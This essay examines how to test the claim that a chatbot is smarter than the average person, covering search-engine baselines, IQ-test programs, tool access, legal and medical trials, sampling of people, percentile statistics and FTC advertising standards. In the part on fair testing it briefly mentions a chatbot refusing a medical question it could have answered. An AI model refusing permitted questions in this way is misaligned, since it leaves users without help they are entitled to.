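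Ilić and Gignac cautiously call what they found "artificial general ability", and they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise that the models picked up in training. Their correlations couldn't have settled how the models compare with people, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose three models get 70%, 80% and 90% on a vocabulary test and 1%, 2% and 3% on counting hidden shapes. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so the model that does better on one test also does better on the other. Yet all three may know more words than the average person while almost always failing to count the shapes.

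## Search engines and other tools as a check on the claim

A tester can ask whether the evidence offered for the chatbot would also show that a search engine, a calculator or a chess program is smarter than the average person. If it would, the evidence doesn't support the claim, unless the person making the claim is willing to call the tool smart as well. This check is simpler than testing for measurement invariance and needs no statistics.

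The check removes bad evidence for the claim, but it can't show that the chatbot isn't smart. A calculator multiplies faster than any physicist, but that doesn't show that physicists aren't smart.

It is best to run the check on a real tool, with a few rules:

1. Choose the tool that is likely to do best on the test, such as a calculator for sums or a search engine for facts.
2. Enter each question as written and accept only the first answer. Someone who rewords the question, tries several searches and picks the most believable result is adding their own intelligence to the tool's.
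3. Use a version without a language model. Google Search now has an "AI Mode", and comparing one chatbot with another is no check at all.
4. Score the tool with the same answer key as the chatbot.

### Facts and arithmetic

In 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared, Liu and Shi gave the same test to 50 search engines and 150 people, 50 each aged 6, 12 and 18 (*Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, 2015). Six of the test's 15 parts checked whether the test-taker could receive a question and give an answer in text, sound and pictures. The other nine parts had four questions each, such as which river is the longest in the world. A search engine got credit only if the right answer was in its first result within three minutes.

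| Part of the test (score in %) | Google | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Translation | 100 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Putting things in order | 0 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Completing an analogy | 0 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Making up a story | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Guessing from clues | 0 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Picking the odd one out | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
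| Finding the rule | 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The scores for people are probably rough, since true averages of 50 people are unlikely to all be multiples of 25, but the pattern is clear enough. On general knowledge, translation and arithmetic alone, with Liu and Shi's weights, Google gets 90% and the 18-year-olds get 80%. If these scores were enough to show intelligence, the Google of 2014 would have been smarter than the average 18-year-old. A chatbot's high score on a quiz of facts and arithmetic is no better evidence that it is smarter than the average person.

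Liu and Shi combined all 15 parts into what they called a "General IQ". Google got 26.5, compared with 55.5 for the 6-year-olds, 84.5 for the 12-year-olds and 97 for the 18-year-olds. These scores are weighted percentages with a maximum of 100, not IQs in the usual sense, which are scaled so that a norm sample averages 100. Twenty psychologists set the weights. Google scored zero on five parts that made up 60% of the total: analogies, stories, guessing from clues, odd ones out and rules.

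*Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) reports that Google's score rose to 47.28 in a new round of tests in 2016, while Microsoft's search engine Bing scored 31.98 and Apple's voice assistant Siri scored 23.94. Liu, Shi and Liu compared these results with the people's scores from 2014. Becker's Hospital Review covered the comparison under the headline *Average 6 year old is smarter than Google's AI, study finds*.

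That headline has the same fault as many headlines about chatbots, but in the opposite direction. In the 2014 data, Google scored above the average 18-year-old on general knowledge, translation and arithmetic combined, but below the average 6-year-old on the weighted total. A writer could use either result to say who was smarter, but readers would learn little from it beyond what a search engine is good at.

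### IQ puzzles

The search engines' zeros for finding the rule might suggest that such puzzles require intelligence. But a small program can solve many of them. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe one that they wrote at Monash University in Australia, in about 960 lines of code. It handles a number series like this:

1. It looks for keywords. If the question contains words such as "next" and "sequence", followed by numbers, the program treats it as a number series.
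2. It compares the series with a short list of patterns that are common in IQ tests, such as adding the same amount each time, multiplying by the same amount, or adding the last two numbers.
3. If a pattern fits, it calculates the next number.

For word puzzles, the program tries every possibility in a word list. For example, such a program can find which two letters go in front of "de", "ke", "lt" and "trix" by working through the list until it reaches "ma". Sanghi and Dowe hadn't yet written the code for several other common types of question, including number grids, compass directions and odd ones out. When the program couldn't process a multiple-choice question, such as one with pictures, they gave it the average score for guessing.

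The program took 12 IQ tests, eight of them from the psychologist Hans Eysenck. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, with an average of 96.27. It scored above 100 on eight of the 12 tests, so on those it was "smarter than the average person" by the standard that headline writers apply to chatbots. It did best on tests with a lot of mathematics and patterns, and worst on those that needed general knowledge and language.

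Sanghi and Dowe also helped the program by rewriting most of the questions before entering them. For example, they typed "2-wi-nt" for the puzzle "wi..nt". They admit that a small change in wording could make the program fail. A person had therefore done part of the work of understanding those questions. A chatbot that gets the same IQ score from the original test page has done more than the program did, but the score doesn't show this difference.

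Sanghi and Dowe write that their result could mean the program has some intelligence. It could also mean, they say, that IQ tests are easy to automate because the examiner only reads out a fixed list of questions, whereas Turing's interrogator can respond to each answer with a harder question. The second reading is much more plausible for a program that can't understand a reworded question.

In 2011, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged computer scientists to build a machine that could take a new set of intelligence tests and earn a real IQ score. He doubted that anyone would try soon. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo, 2012) replied that Sanghi and Dowe already had in 2003, with a program far smaller than Deep Blue or Watson, IBM's quiz-show computer. This reply is only partly convincing, because Sanghi and Dowe had studied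 published IQ tests to find the common question types, and their program would probably have failed the unseen tests that Detterman was proposing.

New puzzles in a familiar style are less of an obstacle to a specialist program than to a search engine. Gizmag, a technology news site, describes a program that Claes Strannegård, a researcher in Gothenburg, developed to solve non-verbal IQ puzzles. A specialist program might therefore do as well on TrackingAI's unpublished questions as GPT-5.6 did.

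Some puzzles test recall. Gizmag gives the example of the series 2, 7, 1, 8, whose next number is 2 because these are the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*. Someone who doesn't know the constant is unlikely to find the answer by reasoning.

### Where the check stops working

Every search engine in Liu and Shi's test scored zero on the last six parts. These included asking for a story about a rainbow, a panda and a hunter, and asking where somebody probably is if they let go of a pen and it floats away. A current chatbot would get nearly all of them right. An ordinary search engine can find an answer only if somebody has already written it down in a form that matches the question.

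The clearest numbers come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that its creators call "Google-proof". Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs got 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field got only 34%, even with access to the web. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would have earned 25%, and searching added at most about nine points. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 especially hard questions. The figures for people come from a larger set of GPQA questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

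Access to information can't explain this gap, because the people could use the web too. But the chatbot may have been trained on the questions, which have been public for years, and that could explain part of it. New questions are still the safest evidence, provided the tester has also tried them on a tool such as a search engine.

A sceptic might answer that some tool can do each thing a chatbot does. A calculator does the sums, a search engine finds the facts, a chess program plays chess and the program from 2003 completes the series. None of them is smart, and a box containing all of them wouldn't be smart either.

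The weakness of this argument is that somebody has to operate the box. To find out how much paint a room needs, that person has to work out which numbers matter, what to look up and which sum to do. In Liu and Shi's study the testers entered each question into the search engine, and in Sanghi and Dowe's they also rewrote the questions. A chatbot does this part itself from a question in ordinary language. The check is therefore most useful for challenging a single result. It is much less useful when one system does well on many kinds of new task, because no simple tool can do the same.

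Passing the check doesn't show that a chatbot is smarter than the average person. The 18-year-old group scored 100% on each of the last six parts of Liu and Shi's test, so a chatbot that also scored 100% would only have matched them. The check only identifies which results are worth comparing with people's.

### Chatbots as a way to use what other people know

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, are a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They think it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents at all. On this view, asking whether a chatbot is smarter than the average person makes as little sense as asking the same about a library.

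Their example is someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application letter. The model's text depends on thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data, and on workers who rated the model's answers. The user benefits from all these people through the model, even though the user seems to be dealing with a machine.

Farrell and colleagues see a model as more than a catalog. A catalog points to what people have written, while a model can also reorganize it, for example by turning an ornate speech into plain language. They compare this with a market price, which condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. They reserve the word "intelligent" for agents that act in a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. They accept that a machine could do this one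 day, but they don't accept that more data and computing power will enable large language models to do it.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who co-wrote the paper, puts the view more bluntly in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He describes the models as "a new form of information retrieval" and finds it as reasonable to fear them as to have nightmares about a card catalog running wild. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which a society stores in forms that others can learn. The alphabet is an example of intellect, because millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. Shalizi thinks that models offer this stored intellect and not creative intelligence.

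The view explains well why models know so much and write so fluently in familiar forms. It also leads to a testable prediction. *AI as social technology*, a 2026 essay by Farrell and Shalizi from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that doing well in common situations makes models do worse in rare ones, and that they have trouble with anything novel. o3 scored an IQ of 136 on public puzzles but 116 on unpublished ones, which fits this prediction.

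Retrieval explains other results less well, because nobody could have looked up the answers. GPT-5.6 later scored 136 on the unpublished puzzles. In a medical trial with ten newly written cases, models from 2024 named a relevant illness 95% of the time when they worked alone. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before.

Shalizi explains the easier cases by saying that a model treats situations that look different as similar, so it can respond sensibly to a request that never occurred in its training data. Retrieval in his sense therefore includes combining and extending what people have written. But if that can include producing a new proof, calling it retrieval no longer helps us identify what the model can't do. Farrell and colleagues may still be right that a model isn't an agent with beliefs and goals of its own, but it could lack these and still be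 better than the average person at diagnosis, puzzles or mathematics.

Using the source of a chatbot's knowledge against it is also problematic, because nearly everything an educated adult knows about history, medicine or grammar came from other people too. We don't take marks off a student's exam because the facts were in the textbook. We want to know whether the student can use those facts on a question the textbook doesn't answer, and it is fair to test a chatbot the same way.

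The comparison with a catalog has also become harder to defend since early 2025. Artificial Analysis now lists many tests in which models run programs, browse the web and produce finished spreadsheets or reports. Unlike a catalog, a model in these tests has to try something else when a step fails.

### Who gets which tools

People use search engines every day, so a tester who compares a chatbot with the average person has to decide whether either of them may search. That decision can change which one scores higher. Suppose that on 100 factual questions a group of people averages 50 right from memory and 85 with a search engine, while a chatbot gets 80 right alone and 90 with web search. The chatbot scores higher if both or neither may search, but the people score higher if only they may.

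| Comparison | Chatbot's lead | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, chatbot alone | +30 | Which of them can answer more without looking anything up? |
| Person with search, chatbot alone | −5 | Is asking the chatbot better than looking it up oneself? |
| Person with search, chatbot with search | +5 | Which gives better answers under normal working conditions? |
| Person alone, chatbot with search | +40 | Is the chatbot a better source than a person answering from memory? |

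All four are reasonable questions, but the last one is a poor basis for calling the chatbot smarter. Much of the 40-point lead comes from the web and would shrink if the people could use it too. It is also easy to make this comparison by accident, because many chatbots search the web without being told to, while people in experiments usually aren't allowed to.

In Google DeepMind's proposal for measuring progress toward AGI, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. Users would also learn little about the product they use from a score for the model alone.

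Burnell and colleagues admit that, under their approach, the same model would seem more intelligent with better software around it, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues let the designers of each test choose the tools, but insist that, at a minimum, people get the same tools as the AI system.

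A test can be unfair even when the chatbot and the person have the same tools, such as a search engine. A chatbot can read 20 web pages in the time a person needs for one, so a strict time limit favors the chatbot. Testers also have to decide whether to allow the tools at all, because a test of mental arithmetic no longer measures that skill if both sides have a calculator.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a deeper reason for letting people keep their tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. In their view, a process that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head should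 also count as thinking when it happens outside.

"The Extended Mind" argues that a notebook can be part of the memory of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on it. If that is right, testing the average adult without a phone is a little like testing Otto without his notebook. But a search engine meets the paper's conditions less well than the notebook does. Otto can easily consult his notes, wrote them down because he believed them, and trusts them automatically. People who search the web often find claims that are new to them and have to decide whether to believe them.

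By the same argument, someone who relies on a chatbot as constantly as Otto relies on his notebook could count it as part of their own mind. Asking whether the person or the chatbot is smarter would then be like asking whether Otto is smarter than his memory. A tester doesn't have to settle this if they state which tools each side had and claim only what the matching row of the table supports.

### Lawyers with legal search tools

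In 2025, the company Vals AI compared lawyers with AI products at legal research. The lawyers could use digital legal search tools. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, reports the overall scores, which combine accuracy, the authority of the sources and how suitable the answer was:

| Who did the research | Score |
|---|---|
| Lawyers with legal search tools | 69% |
| ChatGPT | 74% |
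| Midpage | 76% |
| Alexi | 77% |
| Counsel Stack | 78% |

Midpage, Alexi and Counsel Stack are specialized legal products. ChatGPT was the most accurate of all on many types of question. It lost points on the other two criteria but still did better than the lawyers on both.

Because the lawyers had search tools, a lack of access to legal texts is unlikely to explain their lower score. No average person took part, but someone without legal training would presumably do worse than the lawyers with the same tools, and therefore worse than ChatGPT.

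The lead over the lawyers is less secure, because five points is a small difference and depends on how the graders weighed the three criteria. Critics have also complained that the study left out several of the most widely used legal AI products and every leading general-purpose chatbot except ChatGPT. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have since replaced the version of ChatGPT that was tested. They may well have a larger lead, but confirming that would require a new study.

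### The public and medical questions

A randomized trial in Britain tested something that matters more to most users, which is whether a chatbot helps them to get the right answer. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran it with colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, set it up as follows:

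1. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical cases and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.
2. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the illnesses that each case might involve.
3. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults, chosen to resemble the British population, and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups used a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service.
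4. Each participant worked on up to two cases, choosing a response and naming the illnesses they had considered. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.
5. They also gave the cases directly to the three models, without any participant in between.

| Who answered | Named a relevant illness | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
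| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | about 43% |
| People using their normal sources | about 45% | about 43% |

The 45% is a rough estimate based on Bean and colleagues' finding that the odds of naming a relevant illness were 1.76 times as high for people with their normal sources as for people with a model. The 43% is the average for all four groups, which didn't differ significantly in their choice of response.

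The models working alone did much better at naming illnesses than people with a search engine. The cases were new, so the models couldn't have memorized them. But part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any illness in it was on the doctors' list, so naming more illnesses gave a better chance of being correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The models' advantage in choosing the right response was smaller, and even GPT-4o chose the wrong one about a third of the time.

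Yet the people who used these models did no better than the people who didn't, and they were worse at naming illnesses. Bean and colleagues found that information got lost in two places. First, many participants didn't tell the model enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never gave the rest. Second, the models mentioned a relevant illness in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Only about a third of the illnesses the models suggested were relevant, and participants were poor at telling which.

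Some of the failures came from the models. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The trial shows why "the chatbot is smarter than the average person" and "the average person is smarter with a chatbot" are separate claims. A model can outperform its user and still be little help, because the user decides what to tell it and what to believe. How people and models divide the work also matters. Kahn describes a study in which doctors with ChatGPT made better diagnoses than doctors or ChatGPT alone, but only when ChatGPT gave the first opinion. When the doctor went first, the results were worse than ChatGPT's own.

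Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have overtaken all three that they tested. A current model would probably do better alone. It might also ask better questions and get more of the information it needs from users, but we can't tell that from its exam results. In the trial, some models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching case right. Simulations with a language model playing the patient didn't predict the results either. The simulated patients named a relevant illness 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did.

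## Choosing the people and running a fair comparison

Anyone comparing a chatbot with the average person has to recruit real people, because simulated participants are a poor substitute. The result can depend heavily on who is recruited.

### Who counts as the average person

"The average person" could mean the average of everyone alive, of all adults in one country, of adults who finished secondary school, or of people who do small paid tasks online. Companies don't always say which they mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous AI abilities, notes that a company may describe a model as "above human average" without clearly defining how expert the people in the comparison were.

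The two human scores for MMLU, a popular benchmark, show how much the choice of people matters. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. It reports a score for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and an estimated score for experts.

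| Who answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Online workers | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 43.9% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 9 points higher than the online workers and 46 points lower than the experts. A journalist in 2020 could therefore have cited the same paper to report either that AI had beaten people at a broad academic test or that it was far below human level.

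Neither human score describes the average adult. The online workers weren't a representative sample, and their score was so close to guessing that it may partly reflect low effort. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert score without giving the test to a group of experts. They used the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams, and made an educated guess where they found no such figure. The 89.8% therefore represents an excellent candidate in each of 57 subjects, and nobody is that good at all of them.

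*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models scored around 90% on MMLU by late 2024. That matches a team of specialists and is almost certainly far above the average adult, though there is no average-adult score on MMLU to confirm it.

On some older benchmarks, "human performance" is the combined score of several people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes how researchers got the human scores for SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. On one task, workers had to get at least 65% right to qualify, and the researchers then combined five workers' answers to each question by majority vote, which gave a score of 93.6%. If five people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94% of the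 time. A model that scored 90% would then be below "human performance" but better than each of the five people.

Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world's population as the standard. They propose a scale on which a question's level is −log(p), where p is the share of all people who could answer it. With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in 100 can answer is at level 2. (They estimate a suitable base for each ability and don't simply assume 10.)

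Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world on these questions, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate p. They give it the question, a description of the people who took the test, the share who got it right and a description of the world's population. When they checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, the best version had low errors. But that check doesn't cover estimates for people no test has included, such as adults who never went to school. Relying on a language model's estimate of people is also awkward when the aim is to compare language models with people.

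For most purposes, a random sample of one country's adults is the better choice. It is close to what people usually mean by "the average person", and a tester can recruit it.

### The OECD's survey of adult skills

The best existing data on ordinary adults comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The latest round, in 2022 and 2023, tested literacy, numeracy and problem solving. According to a presentation by Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, 160,000 people took the tests, representing 673 million people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries.

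The average adult's results differ a lot between countries. The OECD reports that 44% of adults in Chile scored at the two lowest levels in all three subjects, compared with 7% in Japan. The same chatbot answers could therefore be above average in Chile and below average in Japan. People aged 55 to 65 did worse on average than younger adults, and the survey stops at 65, so its average is probably somewhat higher than the average for all adults.

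In *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the OECD used an earlier round of the survey to compare AI with adults. In 2021, 11 computer scientists judged whether the AI of the time could answer each question, and the OECD used the majority's judgment. No AI system took the test. The table compares these judgments with the share of questions answered correctly by adults at three of the survey's skill levels.

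| Group | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adults at Level 4 | 86% | 90% |
| AI, in the experts' judgment | about 80% | about 67% |
| Adults at Level 3 | 67% | 74% |
| All adults, on average | 50% | 57% |
| Adults at Level 2 | 41% | 52% |

If the experts were right, AI was ahead of the average adult in both subjects before ChatGPT existed. The OECD judged AI's literacy to be close to that of adults at Level 3, and 90% of adults are at or below that level.

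The literacy result is more reliable than the numeracy result because the experts agreed more about it. On average, 78% of them sided with the majority on each literacy question, compared with 62% on each numeracy question. They disagreed about numeracy partly because some imagined a separate program for each kind of question, while others imagined one system that could handle them all, which is more like a chatbot.

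The experts expected AI to be able to solve both tests completely by 2026. Given the progress since then, that was probably a good forecast, but a fair comparison needs the model's own answers rather than an expert's opinion of the model. The OECD did run GPT models on part of PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. In March 2023, GPT-4 solved 40% of a set of mathematics tasks, while students solved 51% on average (OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023)). GPT-4 was already better than the average student at reading and science. These results are too old to apply to current chatbots, and they concern a different group of people, but giving the model and people the same tasks is the right method.

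### Average score or most people

Even after choosing a group, the tester has to decide what "average" means. If five people score 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, their mean score is 20 and their median, the middle score, is 10. A chatbot that scores 15 is below the mean, yet it beats four of the five people.

A chatbot can also score above the mean but below most people. If five people score 10, 60, 60, 60 and 60, the mean is 50, and a chatbot that scores 55 beats only one of them.

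The mean and median can differ a lot when a few people do far better than the rest, as in chess or programming, or when a few do very badly because they misunderstood the instructions. The median is usually the better choice here, because "smarter than the average person" suggests being ahead of at least half of people. A percentile is better still, because it also shows how far ahead the chatbot is.

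### Google DeepMind's protocol

The most complete plan for such a comparison comes from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published it in March 2026. They divide mental ability into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse
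- problem solving
- social cognition, or understanding other people and responding appropriately

The comparison then has three stages:

1. **Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty.** The tasks should be unpublished, to prevent contamination, and should vary in format and difficulty. They should include some that people find easy and AI finds hard. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
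2. **Give the same tasks to a large sample of people.** The people should be demographically representative of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, which in the US means a high-school degree. They should get the same instructions, sample answers, response format and tools as the AI system.
3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, the tester calculates the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The result is ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty.

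Burnell and colleagues restrict the sample to people with secondary schooling because they want to know how a system would cope with real-world situations, which often require knowledge that people get from formal education. This makes the standard somewhat harder to beat than the average of all adults. If 80% of a country's adults finished secondary school, and a chatbot outperforms 50% of that group and 80% of the remaining adults, it outperforms 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56% of all adults. A report that gave the 50% figure without mentioning the restriction would slightly understate how well the chatbot compares with all adults.

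If a profile puts a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, the system would match almost anyone in the sample at everything tested. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring it to equal the best person in the sample, but a maximum depends on one unusual individual, so its uncertainty is hard to estimate. They also warn that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

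Burnell and colleagues didn't carry out this plan. They profiled three hypothetical systems and found that good tests were largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Earlier proposals generally lacked a human baseline, so nobody had done the whole comparison by March 2026. Anyone who claims that a chatbot has since outperformed the average person should be able to produce results for all ten faculties and describe the people tested.

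Cost is one reason such comparisons are rare and only about a third of benchmarks have a human baseline. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that getting ethics approval, recruiting people and measuring their performance is far slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions. They would rather put the effort into testing people who work with AI, because they think contests between people and AI push developers toward replacing workers. They accept that tests of AI alone answer a different question, and the claim that a chatbot is smarter than the average person depends on the answer to that question.

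### Giving both sides the same chance

A score shows what someone did on one occasion, which may be less than what they can do. Ying and colleagues mention this distinction between performance and competence as a common problem in comparing people with machines. A tired person may skip the last ten questions, and a chatbot may refuse a medical question that it could have answered. Both get zero on those questions for reasons unrelated to ability. In a fair comparison, testers try to remove such reasons on both sides, or at least record them.

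**Effort and payment.** Ying and colleagues paid their online workers $15 an hour. An hourly wage is fair to the workers, but it gives them no financial reason to think hard about a difficult question, whereas a bonus for each correct answer would. The tester can also include a few very easy questions to find people who are clicking at random, but should set the rule for excluding them in advance. If the rule removes people who tried and failed, as the 65% threshold on SuperGLUE might, the remaining group is no longer average. Many chatbot products also let users choose how long the model works on an answer, and the tester should report which setting was used.

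**Time.** A strict time limit favors the chatbot, so the tester should allow enough time for nearly everyone to finish, unless the test is meant to measure speed. A long test should be split over several days. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed as well, but separately from the ten faculties.

**Practice.** A person who has never seen a grid puzzle may lose several points just learning what the task is. A model's training data may include thousands of them. Giving both sides the same few practice questions, with answers, reduces this difference but can't remove it.

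GPT-3's results on MMLU show how much a few examples can matter. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when it saw up to five sample questions with answers before each test question, but only about 37.7% without them. Its lead over the online workers was therefore about 9 points with the examples and 3 without them.

**Wording of the instructions.** Testers often try several prompts, the instructions they give a model, and keep the one that works best. This is reasonable if they choose the prompt using practice questions and don't change it afterwards. If they choose it using the test questions, some of the gain in score is luck. Testers should also try the instructions for human participants on a small group first and rewrite any parts that people find confusing.

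**Repeated runs.** A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so it should take the test several times, and the tester should report the average. Reporting the best run is misleading because the people had only one attempt each. Suppose a chatbot averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 5 across runs, and people average 70 with a standard deviation of 15. The chatbot's best score in ten runs will typically be about 78, which would lift it from the 50th percentile to about the 70th.

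**The same questions.** A human baseline for one version of a test may not apply to another. McCaslin and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures into one with open answers, to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but people's scores on the multiple-choice version couldn't be a baseline for the new one. Readers couldn't notice this mismatch without a clear description of the change.

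**Test difficulty.** Suppose 160 of 400 people get full marks on a 20-question test, and so does the chatbot. It has outscored 240 people, or 60%, and nobody has outscored it. It might be slightly better than average or better than everyone, but the test can't show which. The tester needs harder questions, and should find this out in a trial run before paying 400 people. A test that nearly everyone fails, such as Humanity's Last Exam, similarly can't distinguish among low scorers.

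McCaslin and colleagues' checklist is a good basis for recording all this, even though they designed it for tests about chemical and biological weapons. It covers the exact version of the model, the active safeguards, how the testers prompted the model, the number of runs and the uncertainty. For people, it covers who they were, how the testers recruited them and drew out their best performance, and how their conditions differed from the AI's. It also includes what result would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether the testers wrote that down in advance.

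### How precise a percentile is

Suppose a chatbot outscores 300 of 400 randomly chosen adults. It is then at the 75th percentile of the sample. Another 400 adults would give a slightly different result, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.042

So the chatbot is at the 75th percentile, give or take about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so it would be about 8.5 points with 100 people and about 2 with 1,600.

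The formula assumes a random sample. If the 400 people are all volunteers from one website, the margin of error measures only how much the result would vary among similar volunteers. Those volunteers may differ from the average adult, and recruiting more of them wouldn't reduce that difference.

The formula also treats the chatbot's score as exact, but the score depends on which questions were on the test. If the chatbot got 40 of 50 questions right, or 80%, and those questions were a random selection from all the ones the tester could have asked, the margin of error is about 11 points. If people's scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 15 points, a true score of 69% would put the chatbot at the 47th percentile, and a true score of 91% at the 92nd.

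This range is somewhat too wide, because a harder set of questions would also lower people's scores. But people and chatbots often find different questions hard, as they did on the chemistry test, so much of the uncertainty remains. In this example, using 400 questions would narrow the range to about the 66th to 82nd percentile. A tester with 400 people and 50 questions should therefore usually spend extra money on questions.

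Neither calculation covers construct validity. A test with 10,000 questions and a tiny margin of error can still measure the wrong thing.

### The evidence a seller needs

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has dealt with a similar claim by DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to an online AI service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company never tested whether the service's legal features worked like a human lawyer, and it hired no lawyers to check their quality and accuracy. Its website quoted praise for the "robot lawyer" from the Los Angeles Times, but the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's site where young people post their own writing.

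DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, from January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC (2025)). The FTC's *Decision and Order* also sets conditions for future advertising. They cover any claim about the "relative or absolute performance" of a DoNotPay product that offers professional services, and so include comparisons with people:

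- The company must have its evidence when it makes the claim. It can't advertise first and test later.
- Qualified people must have done the tests or studies objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable.
- The evidence must be sufficient in the light of all the relevant and reliable evidence, including any that points the other way.
- For five years after an advertisement last appears, the company must keep the material it relied on, along with any tests or complaints that call the claim into question.

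The order binds only DoNotPay, and other sellers may face different rules. The order doesn't specifically require testing or outside audits, which the FTC considered unnecessary in this case. US law also generally tolerates vague boasts that no reasonable buyer would take as fact. But the four conditions are a sensible standard for anyone who sells a chatbot as smarter than the average person.

An IQ score would not easily meet the second condition. Psychologists accept IQ tests as accurate for people, but Sühr and colleagues dispute that the tests measure the same thing in chatbots. The last two conditions would make it hard to run ten tests and advertise only the best one.

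A seller who has done the comparison in the example could safely advertise that a named version of its chatbot outscored 300 of 400 randomly chosen US adults on 50 new reasoning questions. To advertise the chatbot as "smarter than the average person", the seller would need results of this quality for a broad range of abilities, and a good argument for how to combine them.

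## A worked example: people and chatbots on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is one of the best-documented comparisons of AI models with ordinary people. It was made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded. Like his earlier puzzles, it tests how efficiently a player learns something new. When the foundation released it in March 2026, it reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, while leading AI models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. None of these figures is a direct comparison between a chatbot and the average person, but the foundation has published enough detail to work out most of that comparison.

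### The games

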